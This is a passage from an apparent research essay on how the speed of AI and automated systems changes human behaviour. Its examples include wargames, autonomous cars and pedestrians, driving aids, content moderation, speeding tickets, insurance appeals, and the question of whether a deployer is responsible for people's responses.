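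Knowing about the rival's AI made no statistically significant difference to how much nuclear risk the players saw. But after the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, players who didn't know about the AI chose a stronger conventional response. Some who did know discussed attacking the rival's decision-making systems, partly to slow the crisis down and partly to weaken its ability to retaliate at machine speed. A system's speed could therefore make it a target. Attacking it might also blind the rival and set off an automatic response.

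With only 29 players, the games could easily have missed a moderate effect on nuclear risk. Both fictional states also had second-strike forces, so the A/B rule would predict little temptation to launch a nuclear first strike anyway. A stronger test would vary both the rival's speed and how well the players' own weapons could survive an attack.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran provides evidence from real fighting. AI Frontiers reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, using AI to help track and select them. Iran also used AI in its targeting. Iranian forces later tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before circling American drones could find and destroy them. Each side then had to work out whether it had hit its target or needed to try again. This cycle, which one military analysis called a "90-second war", continued for months.

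The Iranian crews behaved much as the A/B rule would suggest. If they expected the Americans to destroy a launcher soon, they had little to lose by firing it before then. But they were choosing when to fire in a war that had already begun, which is a much easier decision than starting one. Crews would also hurry if slower aircraft were hunting them, so the example doesn't show how much of the change came from AI.

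### Confidence-building measures

Rivals can try to reduce the risk of a mistaken attack through confidence-building measures, which are usually less formal than arms-control treaties. They include sharing information, allowing observers, agreeing on rules for military encounters and limiting forces' readiness to fight. In terms of the A/B rule, these measures can give each side less reason to expect an attack, and limits on readiness can also make a surprise attack less damaging.

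In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz suggests that countries could go further by jointly pledging to keep a person in control of nuclear launches, even if they use AI to detect attacks. He also proposes an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict between the two navies. Countries would tell each other about the autonomous systems they had deployed, so that an accident would be less likely to be mistaken for an attack.

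The countries that most need such limits may be the least willing to accept them. A government that fears losing its leaders and weapons in a sudden attack may see automatic retaliation as its best protection. Limits are also hard to verify, because an observer can't tell how much autonomy a system has by looking at it. Schelling noticed the same difficulty with warning systems. Two countries might both benefit from making theirs less sensitive, but neither could see how long the other's officers would wait to be sure of an attack.

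Some precautions don't require an agreement. Phua suggests that before acting on an AI-assisted warning, leaders should ask whether others will see the response, whether it can be reversed, and whether it creates commitments or closes off later options. A government could begin with steps that its rival won't see or that are easy to undo. Schelling suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its rival's warning system. A more accurate system could make the rival feel safer and reduce the risk that it attacks by mistake, though he warned that some improvements might lead countries to accept more false alarms.

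## Do people cooperate more, or take more risks, with a machine that reacts at once?

Fear of a fast rival may push a government to attack early, but the prospect of a fast response can encourage people to cooperate. Cheating is pointless if a machine responds before the cheat has gained much. Quick reactions can also encourage risk-taking, because people can be careless without getting hurt if a machine brakes or gives way in time. The effect depends largely on whether the machine uses its speed to punish people or to protect them.

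### When cheating no longer pays

*A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) provides the clearest evidence that quick responses encourage cooperation. Students played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In one version, each player earned 10 points a minute while both cooperated and 4 while both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 18 points a minute and the other earned nothing. Each game lasted 60 seconds, and then everyone got a new anonymous partner.

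Some students could switch between cooperating and cheating at any moment, and saw their partner's switches at once. Others played in eight steps of 7.5 seconds and learned their partner's choice only at the end of each step. A third group made a single choice for the whole minute. Across four versions of the payoffs, the median rate of mutual cooperation among experienced players was 89% when they could switch at any moment, 25% with eight steps and zero with a single choice.

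The payoffs help to explain the difference. Players who could switch freely typically responded to cheating in about 0.6 seconds. In the version above, a player who cheats earns an extra 8 points a minute until the partner responds, then loses 6 points a minute for the rest of the game. Against a partner who would otherwise cooperate to the end, cheating gains points overall only in the last second and a half. With eight steps, it does so in either of the last two, a quarter of the game. Each player also wants to cheat just before the other does, so cooperation can break down more easily when the profitable period is longer.

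Players also lose less by cooperating first when responses are quick. A player who stops cheating first earns nothing until the partner follows, but this loss is small if the partner follows within a second. Of the pairs that began with at least one player cheating, 95% reached mutual cooperation at some point, typically within three seconds.

In further sessions with the same payoffs, Friedman and Oprea divided the minute into between two and 60 steps. Players never settled into cooperating with two or four steps, but with 60 they cooperated almost as often as when they could switch freely. Standard theory predicts constant cheating in any game with a known end, so Friedman and Oprea derived a different prediction by assuming that players will accept slightly less than the best possible payoff. If τ is the reaction time as a share of the game, their formula for this version predicts a cooperation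 rate of about 1 − 4.24τ. That gives 96% with free switching and 47% with eight steps, compared with observed rates of 89% and 50%.

The experiment isolates the effect of speed unusually well, because the payoffs and the length of the game stayed the same while the frequency of choices changed. But both players were people and equally fast, so it doesn't show what happens when one player is a faster machine.

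People may treat a machine differently even if it plays the same way. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot and were told, truthfully or not, which it was. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when players were told they faced a bot. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. They would still have a selfish reason to cooperate with a fast machine that punished cheating, but not with one that always cooperated.

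Third parties may not welcome the cooperation either. Friedman and Oprea open their paper with the example of a computer system that let US airlines adjust fares quickly and monitor their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped airlines keep prices high, which cost passengers up to $2 billion.

### When a reliable car invites people to step out

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to model a street crossing as a game of chicken between pedestrian and car, in which each side wants the other to give way but a collision is the worst outcome for both. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball explains that even pedestrians who have the right of way usually yield to human drivers, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car is neither, and it follows the law, so a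 pedestrian can step out and expect it to stop if it has enough distance to brake.

Suppose crossing immediately saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and she considers a collision as bad as losing a million seconds. She should step out only if the chance that the car won't stop is below 1 in 100,000. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 with human drivers and 1 in a million with automated cars, she waits for the human drivers but crosses in front of the automated cars. She now takes a small risk that she used to avoid, which offsets some of the safety that the cars provide. She is still better off by her own reckoning, but the passengers who wait for her are worse off.

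Millard-Ball expects automated cars to be slow in dense city centres as a result, and some trips to shift to walking and cycling. Planners could respond by fencing off the pavements or by making streets friendlier to pedestrians. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports his caveat that pedestrians may hesitate while they can't tell which cars a computer is driving.

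### Separating speed from caution and predictability

A pedestrian who steps out in front of a self-driving car may be relying on its quick reactions, on its being programmed to stop, or on her ability to predict that it will. Millard-Ball's argument is mostly about the last two. Pedestrians would behave in much the same way around a car that reacted no faster than a person but constantly monitored the road and always gave way.

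Reaction speed matters most at short distances. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres a second (36 km/h) and needs 10 metres to stop once it starts braking. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 25 metres in all, while software that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs only 12. If both are equally likely to brake for a pedestrian, the software's faster reaction lets someone step out between 12 and 25 metres ahead of the car without being hit. Beyond 25 metres the faster reaction makes no difference, and within 10 metres no reaction is fast enough.

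Automated vehicles can be very cautious but slow to react. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested a driving system called Autoware.Universe behind another vehicle. The system never hit that vehicle in 120 runs. While cruising, it typically stayed at least 8.5 seconds behind, and the testers considered anything above 2.2 seconds more cautious than normal. When the vehicle ahead moved off, the system typically took 2 seconds to follow. That doesn't show that it brakes slowly, but *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study of real traffic in which automated cars responded more slowly than human drivers to various events. If people take risks around such cars, fast reactions may not be the reason.

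### What pedestrians do

Surveys support the prediction that people will take more risks. *Wait or cross?*, a paper on pedestrians and automated trucks (2026), summarises an Australian survey in which 493 people were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers. In a Chinese survey of 589 people, those who trusted automated vehicles more were also more willing to cross. But both surveys measured only what people said they would do. There is even less evidence about cyclists, although Millard-Ball expects them to ride more boldly in traffic too.

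*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested behaviour with a real vehicle that sometimes refused to slow down. This was meant to avoid the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot that always yields gets stuck because people learn to push in front of it. Each of 27 people crossed the vehicle's path 20 times, and the pedestrian eventually won 57% of the recorded moments of conflict. That figure is a poor guide to who would win on a street, because the experimenter kept moving the vehicle's starting point to make the contests close.

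The vehicle also carried a person who could cut its power and who made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had deliberately tested this person and would have been less aggressive without the safeguard. They took more risks because they expected a human, rather than a fast machine, to protect them. The vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres a second, and pedestrians had to take tiny steps, so a collision would have been far less frightening than in traffic.

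In *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026), a virtual-reality experiment with 54 participants, people found crossing riskier around automated trucks than around smaller vehicles, and crossed more cautiously. Trucks have limited braking ability, so this is consistent with people judging whether an automated vehicle can stop as well as whether it is programmed to. But trucks are also large and block the view of other traffic, which could explain the caution.

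Real robotaxis don't always stop, either. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes a test in San Francisco in which more than a dozen Waymo cars failed to stop for a *Washington Post* journalist at a marked crossing in one week. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old crossing the road near a school in Santa Monica, according to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The crash shows that anyone who counts on a car to stop could be hurt, though nothing in the findings suggests that the child was doing so.

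### What drivers do

Drivers seem to take somewhat more risk when cutting in ahead of robotaxis. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used recordings from Waymo cars to compare 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo with 3,172 ahead of nearby human drivers. The median gap was 7.6 metres for Waymo cars and 9.6 metres for human drivers. The difference was similar when comparing cars moving at similar speeds.

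However, the closest cut-ins, with gaps under 5 metres, were less common ahead of Waymo cars (9% of cases) than ahead of human drivers (14%). A short gap is also less dangerous than it sounds, because drivers cutting in were usually going faster than the Waymo car, so in about nine cases in ten the gap wasn't closing at that moment.

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may exploit a car they know won't compete for the space, or they may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably and that a shorter gap is safe. A passenger in Wuhan, quoted in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), blamed the robotaxi's strict rule-following for its constant hard braking when other cars changed lanes or overtook. None of this shows whether drivers would leave more room if the cars were equally cautious but slower to react.

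Rahmani and colleagues review several studies in which people followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. In one experiment, only people who trusted the technology did so, which suggests that people's expectations matter as well as how the car drives. Other researchers doubt the findings from real traffic, partly because the automated cars collect the data themselves and drive differently from the cars around them.

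A change in traffic can also look like adaptation when nobody has adapted. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), the share of following time that drivers in a simulator spent dangerously close to the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5% to 18.1% when more of the trucks were automated. This happened because drivers were behind trucks more often, and they kept a longer distance from trucks anyway. The researchers detected no change in how drivers followed.

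### When the car in front brakes too soon

A car that reacts faster than the driver behind it can create a danger even if it works exactly as its designers intended. Suppose two cars are travelling at 10 metres a second when a child runs into the road. If both drivers see the child and react in 1.5 seconds, they brake together and the distance between them stays the same. If software in the front car reacts in 0.2 seconds instead, the driver behind starts braking 1.3 seconds after the front car. The gap shrinks by 13 metres, so the cars collide if they started less than 13 metres apart.

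If the driver behind can't see the child and responds only to the brake lights, she starts braking 1.5 seconds after the front car does, however quickly the person or machine driving that car reacted. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) describes how such delays build up along a line of cars and can cause a chain of collisions.

These collisions are first-order effects if people follow as closely as they always have. Drivers who learn that automated cars brake early could make the road safer by leaving more room, but many of the studies above suggest that they leave less. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) reports that rear-end crashes are common among crashes involving automated vehicles. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) cites a finding that these vehicles are more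 prone to rear-end crashes in automated mode than when a person drives.

Crash counts can't show that fast braking is responsible. An automated car might surprise the driver behind by stopping where a human would have carried on, however quickly it reacted. Rahmani and colleagues found that automated cars kept larger safety margins at junctions without traffic lights, but that their caution could create situations human drivers didn't expect. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would need to compare cars that brake equally hard for the same hazards but after different delays.

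### Braking aids and steering aids

An automatic aid can also change how people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) paired 300 people online and had them drive small robot cars towards each other on a single-lane road. Players earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the far end quickly. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a car's speed by 75%, and a player who crashed and never arrived earned nothing. In the main experiment, each pair played ten rounds under the same conditions, so they could take turns giving way.

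Some cars only gave a warning. Others braked automatically, stopping once when they came close to an obstacle, but the driver still had to decide who would give way. A third group had automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment if the driver did nothing. When players couldn't send messages, one gave way in 34.6% of rounds with only a warning, 48.6% with automatic braking and 4.7% with automatic steering. Crashes became less common with automatic steering, but not significantly less common with automatic braking.

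Automatic steering removed the main reason to give way, which was to avoid a crash. Suppose a clear run is worth 10, giving way is worth 6 and a crash is worth nothing. Without the aid, a player who expects the other to keep going should give way. If automatic steering makes a head-on meeting worth 7, driving straight on is better whatever the other player does. The players would average 8 each if they took turns giving way, but neither has a reason to give way first.

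Automatic braking slowed the cars, which gave players more time to work out who would yield. Players with automatic steering drove faster, and even those who swerved early often did so too late for the other player to benefit. When players could send the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you!", they took turns in 24.7% of rounds without an aid and 32% with automatic braking, but never with automatic steering. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, also found no turn-taking with automatic steering among 120 new pairs, whether the cars were real or virtual.

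People sometimes gave way even with fast automatic protection. In another version, the car braked automatically, and if the driver pressed on, it slowed by 75% and then swerved. Relying on the aid now took longer than giving way. Without messages, players behaved much as they did with automatic braking alone. This suggests that the time lost by relying on the aid mattered more than whether it acted automatically. The experiment didn't vary how quickly the aids reacted, so it can't isolate the effect of speed.

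Automatic steering also had a clear benefit. Players who could send messages earned an average of 65 cents a round with it, compared with 56 cents without an aid. They gave up taking turns but reached the end sooner.

Shirado and colleagues then switched off the steering aid for some pairs after five rounds. These players did not give way significantly more often than they were projected to with the aid still on. When other pairs gained the aid halfway through, they quickly stopped giving way. The researchers conclude that an aid can weaken habits of cooperation that take time to rebuild. But only 15 pairs lost the aid, and they played just five more rounds together, so the result doesn't show how long the effect would last or whether players would treat a new partner the same way.

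## How do people adapt to being judged quickly and constantly?

Players with automatic steering stopped giving way because it protected them from crashing. Software that judges people may make them more careful, since it can penalise them within seconds. They may avoid acts that come close to breaking a rule, learn how to pass the check, or accept a wrong decision because contesting it takes too long.

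### Detecting a breach and assessing a person

A speed camera detects a breach, since a driver either is or isn't over the limit at a given moment. A credit score assesses a person by placing them on a scale, using evidence from months or years. Susser argues that more frequent judgment changes assessment much more than the detection of breaches. An ankle monitor that checks its wearer's location more often only raises the alarm sooner, but a score that changes with every new piece of data starts to work like a set of tripwires. This takes some of the "give" out of the system, because people have less time to notice a mistake and make up for it.

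Suppose a borrower's wages arrive late, so she makes a payment on the 20th that was due on the 3rd. A lender that checks for overdue payments only on the last day of the month finds nothing wrong, but one that rescores her every night cuts her credit limit on the 4th. To avoid this, she might keep $500 in her current account instead of using it to pay off card debt at 20% interest. That protects her score but costs her $100 a year in interest.

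Frequent checks also create more chances for error. Suppose each time a system checks someone who stays just within the rules, it has a 1% chance of flagging them by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, a monthly check gives that person a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, but a daily check gives them a 26% chance of at least one over 30 days. Daily checks therefore give them a much stronger reason to stay well within the rules. Real mistakes are often not independent, since software that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it again. People can then learn to avoid the phrase and pass the check without changing what they mean.

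### What people do after a machine deletes their comment

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examines how people respond to Facebook's automated moderation, using 412 million comments by adults in the United States. Software scored each comment for how likely it was to break Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above a certain score from anyone using the default settings. Above a higher score, it deleted the comment immediately and warned the commenter. Comments just above and just below the deletion threshold were very similar, so the researchers could attribute differences in the commenters' later behaviour to the deletion.

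Facebook users with no recent violations broke the rules less often after Facebook deleted one of their comments. Those whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted over the next week, and deletion reduced this by 0.12. The reduction persisted over four weeks. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect. In threads with no more than 20 comments, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other participants, although Facebook gave them no sign that it had removed anything. These participants were probably responding to a calmer conversation rather than to fear of the filter.

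Deletion also led people to post about 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, when they would usually have posted 13. They held back nearly 40 comments for each one that Facebook would have hidden or deleted, so most of those comments would probably have stayed up. Some people may have been avoiding anything borderline, while others may have been annoyed. Over four weeks, the researchers could no longer detect a drop in commenting.

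The improvement in behaviour may be smaller than it looks. The study counted a comment as rule-breaking only if Facebook hid or deleted it, so a commenter who learned to word threats so that the software missed them would appear to have reformed.

The researchers didn't compare fast deletions with slow ones, so these results concern automated deletion in general. Human moderators seem to have a similar effect. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) found that people broke fewer rules after moderators removed their comments from ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. Removal can therefore change behaviour even when it isn't done at a machine's speed, but the two studies are too different to show whether speed increases the effect.

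### Prompt and late speeding tickets

A Czech study of speeding tickets isolates the effect of delay much better. In 1764, the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria argued that punishment is more useful the sooner it follows the crime, and many researchers still agree. *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024) tested this in Říčany, a town near Prague with automatic cameras on five commuter roads. When the cameras were new, administrative problems delayed some tickets by up to three months. Later, Dušek and Traxler had the office's software put tickets in a random order, so staff sent some within four days and others typically after two to four weeks.

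After receiving a ticket, drivers were 34% to 44% less likely to speed. The effect lasted, and it was about the same size whether the ticket came promptly or late. Dušek and Traxler suggest that drivers learn from any ticket that speeding is punished. The cameras had no flash or warning signs, so many drivers may not have known about them. Prompt tickets still had the advantage of slowing drivers down sooner.

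Delay did affect payment. When a ticket took more than four weeks to go out, car owners were 7% to 9% less likely to pay the fine on time. Weaker evidence suggested that sending tickets within two days increased prompt payment. The researchers' explanation is that a late ticket makes the office look ineffective, and perhaps equally slow to pursue an unpaid fine. Car owners seem to have used the speed of one decision to predict how well the authority would enforce the next.

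The cameras measured speed only on their own stretches of road, so the data can't show whether drivers also slowed down elsewhere. The findings are also based on small fines, about $40 for most offences. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2022), an earlier study, found that receiving a ticket had a similar effect, reducing the speeding rate by a third.

Drivers can also respond to a camera by changing who gets the blame. In July 2022, the Australian state of Queensland raised its speeding fines and, for drivers 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, increased the penalty from one demerit point to three. Drivers can lose their licence if they get twelve points within three years, so the system assesses a driver's record as well as detecting breaches. In *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026) found that drivers subject to the higher points penalty were 4.6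 percentage points less likely to reoffend. They found no comparable change among drivers whose fines rose but whose points stayed the same.

More car owners in the group also told the authorities that somebody else had been driving. The increase occurred with mobile cameras, which may photograph a car from behind, but not with fixed cameras, which show the driver's face. Gauriot and Wisniewska can't tell which of these statements were false, but the pattern suggests that some owners were passing their points to other people. Like the Uber drivers who logged off to trigger surge pricing, they had learned how the system worked and changed what it recorded. A harsher penalty caused this, as the speed of punishment stayed the same.

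### When fast decisions create slow appeals

Říčany's cameras could record offences faster than its staff could process them, so tickets piled up until the office hired more people and changed its procedures. Appeals can create a similar bottleneck. Susser points out that a faster first decision may only move the burden of errors to a later stage. Social media companies automated their moderation and for a time accepted the mistakes. When users demanded the right to contest decisions, the companies had to build slow, complicated appeals processes, though Facebook already gave some prominent users a more careful review before deleting their posts.

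Suppose a service makes a million automated decisions a day and gets 1% of them, or 10,000, wrong. If people appeal 20% of the errors and none of the correct decisions, 2,000 appeals arrive each day. Thirty reviewers who each handle 50 appeals a day can clear 1,500, so the queue grows by 500 a day. After 60 days, 30,000 cases are waiting and a new appeal takes 20 days to reach a reviewer.

The delay then discourages half the people who would have appealed. Only 1,000 appeals now arrive each day, so the reviewers clear the queue in another 60 days. From then on they correct 1,000 errors a day instead of 1,500. A manager who sees no backlog and a third fewer successful appeals might conclude that the software has become more accurate. It still makes 10,000 errors a day, but 9,000 of them now go unappealed, up from 8,000.

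This backlog comes from the service's throughput, not its reaction time, so delaying each decision wouldn't reduce it. Ten more reviewers or a lower error rate would stop the queue growing.

### Insurance denials and AI-written appeals

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna used an algorithm to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, according to a ProPublica investigation summarised by IntuitionLabs (2026). They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. If patients appealed just 1% of those denials and each appeal took a reviewer half an hour, the appeals would take 1,500 hours.

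Few patients appeal when an insurer denies a claim. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans bought through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers denied about 85 million claims for care from providers in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 3 in every 1,000, and insurers upheld the denial in 66% of appeals.

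These figures don't show that fast decisions made patients give up. Some denials were for duplicate claims or missing information, and providers could sometimes get paid by sending a new claim instead of appealing. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 34% of people with marketplace plans knew they could appeal to an outside body. A policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) partly blames the low appeal rate on insurers' explanations being hard to understand, which would be a problem even if decisions were slow.

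Some insurance plans require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers took a median of about one day to decide standard requests in 2025, although the rules allowed them about two weeks. KFF thinks AI and other technology probably explain part of this speed. When patients or doctors appealed a denial, insurers reversed it in 43% of cases in marketplace plans, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 67% in Medicare Advantage, private cover mainly for older people.

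High reversal rates suggest that more people could win if they appealed, but they don't show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. People may appeal only their strongest cases, and some win because they supply documents missing from the original request. Appeals have also become more common in Medicare Advantage, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that automation makes people give up. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of denials in 2024, up from 7.5% in 2019.

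Doctors also spend about 13 hours a week on prior authorization, according to a 2025 American Medical Association survey of 1,000 physicians. In the same survey, 74% said denials had increased over the previous five years.

Patients and doctors have begun to automate their side as well. In November 2025, Stateline's *AI vs. AI* described how they were using AI tools to fight denials and medical bills. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* describes Claimable, a company whose software drafts appeal letters using insurance law, legal precedents and medical research, then sends them to the insurer. Hospitals have adopted their own tools to manage authorizations and appeals.

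Faster writing can make a small claim worth contesting. Suppose a patient could recover $300 and thinks she has a one in three chance of winning, so an appeal is worth $100 to her on average. She won't appeal if it takes five hours of her time, which she values at $25 an hour, but she will if software cuts the work to one hour.

More appeals could either overwhelm the reviewers or push insurers to make fewer mistakes. In the backlog example, if AI-written letters doubled the share of errors that people appeal, from 20% to 40%, the queue would grow by 2,500 a day instead of 500. To stop it growing without hiring anyone, the service would have to cut its errors from 10,000 a day to 3,750. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* suggests that easier appeals could discourage inappropriate denials. An insurer could also automate its handling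 of appeals, which might clear the queue without making the decisions any better.

It is too early to say which response is more common. KFF's counts of appeals run only to 2024, and insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals they received in 2025. Reversal rates alone can't show whether AI has led more patients to appeal.

### Do people trust a quick answer?

Whether people contest a fast decision may depend on what they think its speed means. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants, in which delay reduced trust in algorithms but increased trust in people. In one study, participants rated the accuracy of sales forecasts out of seven. Human forecasts averaged 4.85 when they came slowly and 3.34 when they came quickly. An algorithm's forecasts averaged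 4.69 when slow and 4.91 when quick, a much smaller difference.

Most participants thought forecasting was hard for people but easy for algorithms. They took delay as a sign of effort from either, but only a person's effort made the forecast seem better. When told that a prediction was difficult because little information was available, participants generally rated slower predictions as more accurate.

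The preference for quick algorithms also affected choices with money at stake. In the last of the seven studies, 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches and picked three, earning a small bonus for each correct one. Some predictions had supposedly taken about 1 to 3 seconds, and others about 11 to 13. Participants made 63.5% of their picks from the faster group, although the response times were random.

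People seem to react differently to chatbots. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, asked 240 people to use one for writing or advice, and varied how long it took to start answering. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds did. Many took the delay as a sign of deliberation. This may be because people think writing and giving advice are harder for a machine than forecasting, which would fit the earlier findings. The delay didn't change how participants used the chatbot.

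How an answer appears can matter more than how long it takes. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed votes on a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models. When a model had already answered the same question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed a stored one all at once. Among 265 texts that some visitors saw appear gradually and others saw all at once, the gradual version won 57% of its decisive votes and the instant version won 29%. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect.

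Chen and colleagues found that visitors valued seeing the text unfold, but not the extra delay. Making visitors wait longer for a gradually appearing answer didn't detectably improve its chances. When heavy traffic slowed the first answers, visitors became less likely to ask a second question, by 1.3 percentage points for each doubling of the wait.

These experiments concern speed, although the French one also changed how the text was displayed. But the participants were evaluating a machine's answers, and it wasn't making decisions that affected them. A quick refusal might look competent in a simple case and careless in a complicated one, but someone who has lost money because of it has a reason to appeal either way.

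### Adapting to a prediction

People may also change their behaviour simply because they believe that a machine can predict it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. Participants could take either Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and otherwise nothing. The contents could not change after the prediction, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone.

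In the first experiment, 41% of participants gave up the sure dollar when they thought an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they thought a random wheel had set the contents. In a larger experiment, 42% to 45% gave it up with AI and 15% without it. Across both experiments, belief in an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. No AI had predicted anything. Participants had no information about the system's accuracy, but on average they thought it did better than chance.

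Some people also kept the belief after bad predictions. In another experiment, people played five rounds in which the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. Fewer and fewer took only Box B, but 31% still did in the last round. As more people took both boxes, the prediction was right more often, even though the system had not changed.

Naito and Shirado found the same tendency in imagined situations, including a job interview, which suggests it could affect how people behave when software assesses them. The prediction always came before the choice and participants never saw how long it took, so the effect doesn't depend on speed. Predictions by humans had the effect too. In the imagined situations, people chose the equivalent of taking only Box B 37% of the time when a human expert had predicted their choice, and 27% of the time when an AI system had.

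## Is a deployer responsible for how other people respond?

The borrower who keeps $500 idle to protect her credit score loses $100 a year in interest. She chose to do this because her lender decided to rescore her every night, but the lender didn't charge her the $100. Whether it counts as a cost of the lender's system depends on how far a deployer, the organisation that puts a system into use, is responsible for how other people respond to it.

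### The case for counting the harm

The argument for counting such harms has four premises:

1. The deployer can foresee that people will respond in a harmful way.
2. The system's speed advantage helps to bring that response about, so there would be less of it if the same decisions came more slowly.
3. The deployer could choose otherwise, for example by using a slower system or none.
4. If someone can foresee that a choice will help to bring about a harm, and an available alternative would avoid it, the harm counts in judging the choice.

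It follows that the harm counts in judging the deployment.

The first three premises are factual, and any of them can be false. For example, applicants who open extra credit cards to raise their scores would do so however slowly the bank replied, so the second premise is false in their case, and any harm counts against the scoring rule rather than the speed of the decision. The fourth premise is moral, and most of the dispute is about it. The argument also applies to benefits, so if prompt tickets make drivers slow down sooner, the town can take credit for that.

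A harm can count against a system without being reason enough to stop using it. If nightly rescoring costs careful borrowers $100,000 a year in interest but saves borrowers $300,000 through cheaper loans, the lender may be right to keep it. The lender should still count the $100,000, because weekly rescoring might save almost as much and cost borrowers far less.

Counting a harm is also different from blaming someone for it. Suppose the lender ran a careful trial, saw no sign that borrowers would hold money back, and discovered after a year that they did. Nobody deserves blame for the harm done that year. But the lender can now foresee the effect, so it has to count the harm when it decides whether to continue. The philosopher Bernard Williams makes a similar distinction in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973). He uses "responsibility" in a "fairly modest sense", which requires only that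 a person can reflect on what they ought to do and then decide, and treats blame between people as a separate matter.

One person's responsibility for a harm doesn't necessarily reduce another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, when several people's wrongful acts combine to cause a harm, Anglo-American law commonly holds each of them fully liable. Similarly, a slow shop could be wrong to raise its prices without making its fast rival any less responsible.

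A deployer might deny the third premise by arguing that a competitor would have installed the same system anyway. Williams describes a similar case. George, a chemist who badly needs work, can get a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He objects to such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thinks utilitarianism obviously tells George to accept, and that many people would wonder whether this could be right.

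If a competitor really would install the same software next week, refusing to install it prevents only a week of harm, and an assessment should count only that week. A deployer who goes ahead is still to blame. The law generally holds the person who caused a harm liable even if somebody else was about to cause it. The prediction about the competitor also needs evidence, because it can be self-fulfilling. Three shops might each install repricing software only because each expects the others to.

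### When somebody else makes the final choice

A deployer can also reply that it didn't raise anyone else's prices or stop anyone else's research, and that the people who decided to do those things should be held responsible for them.

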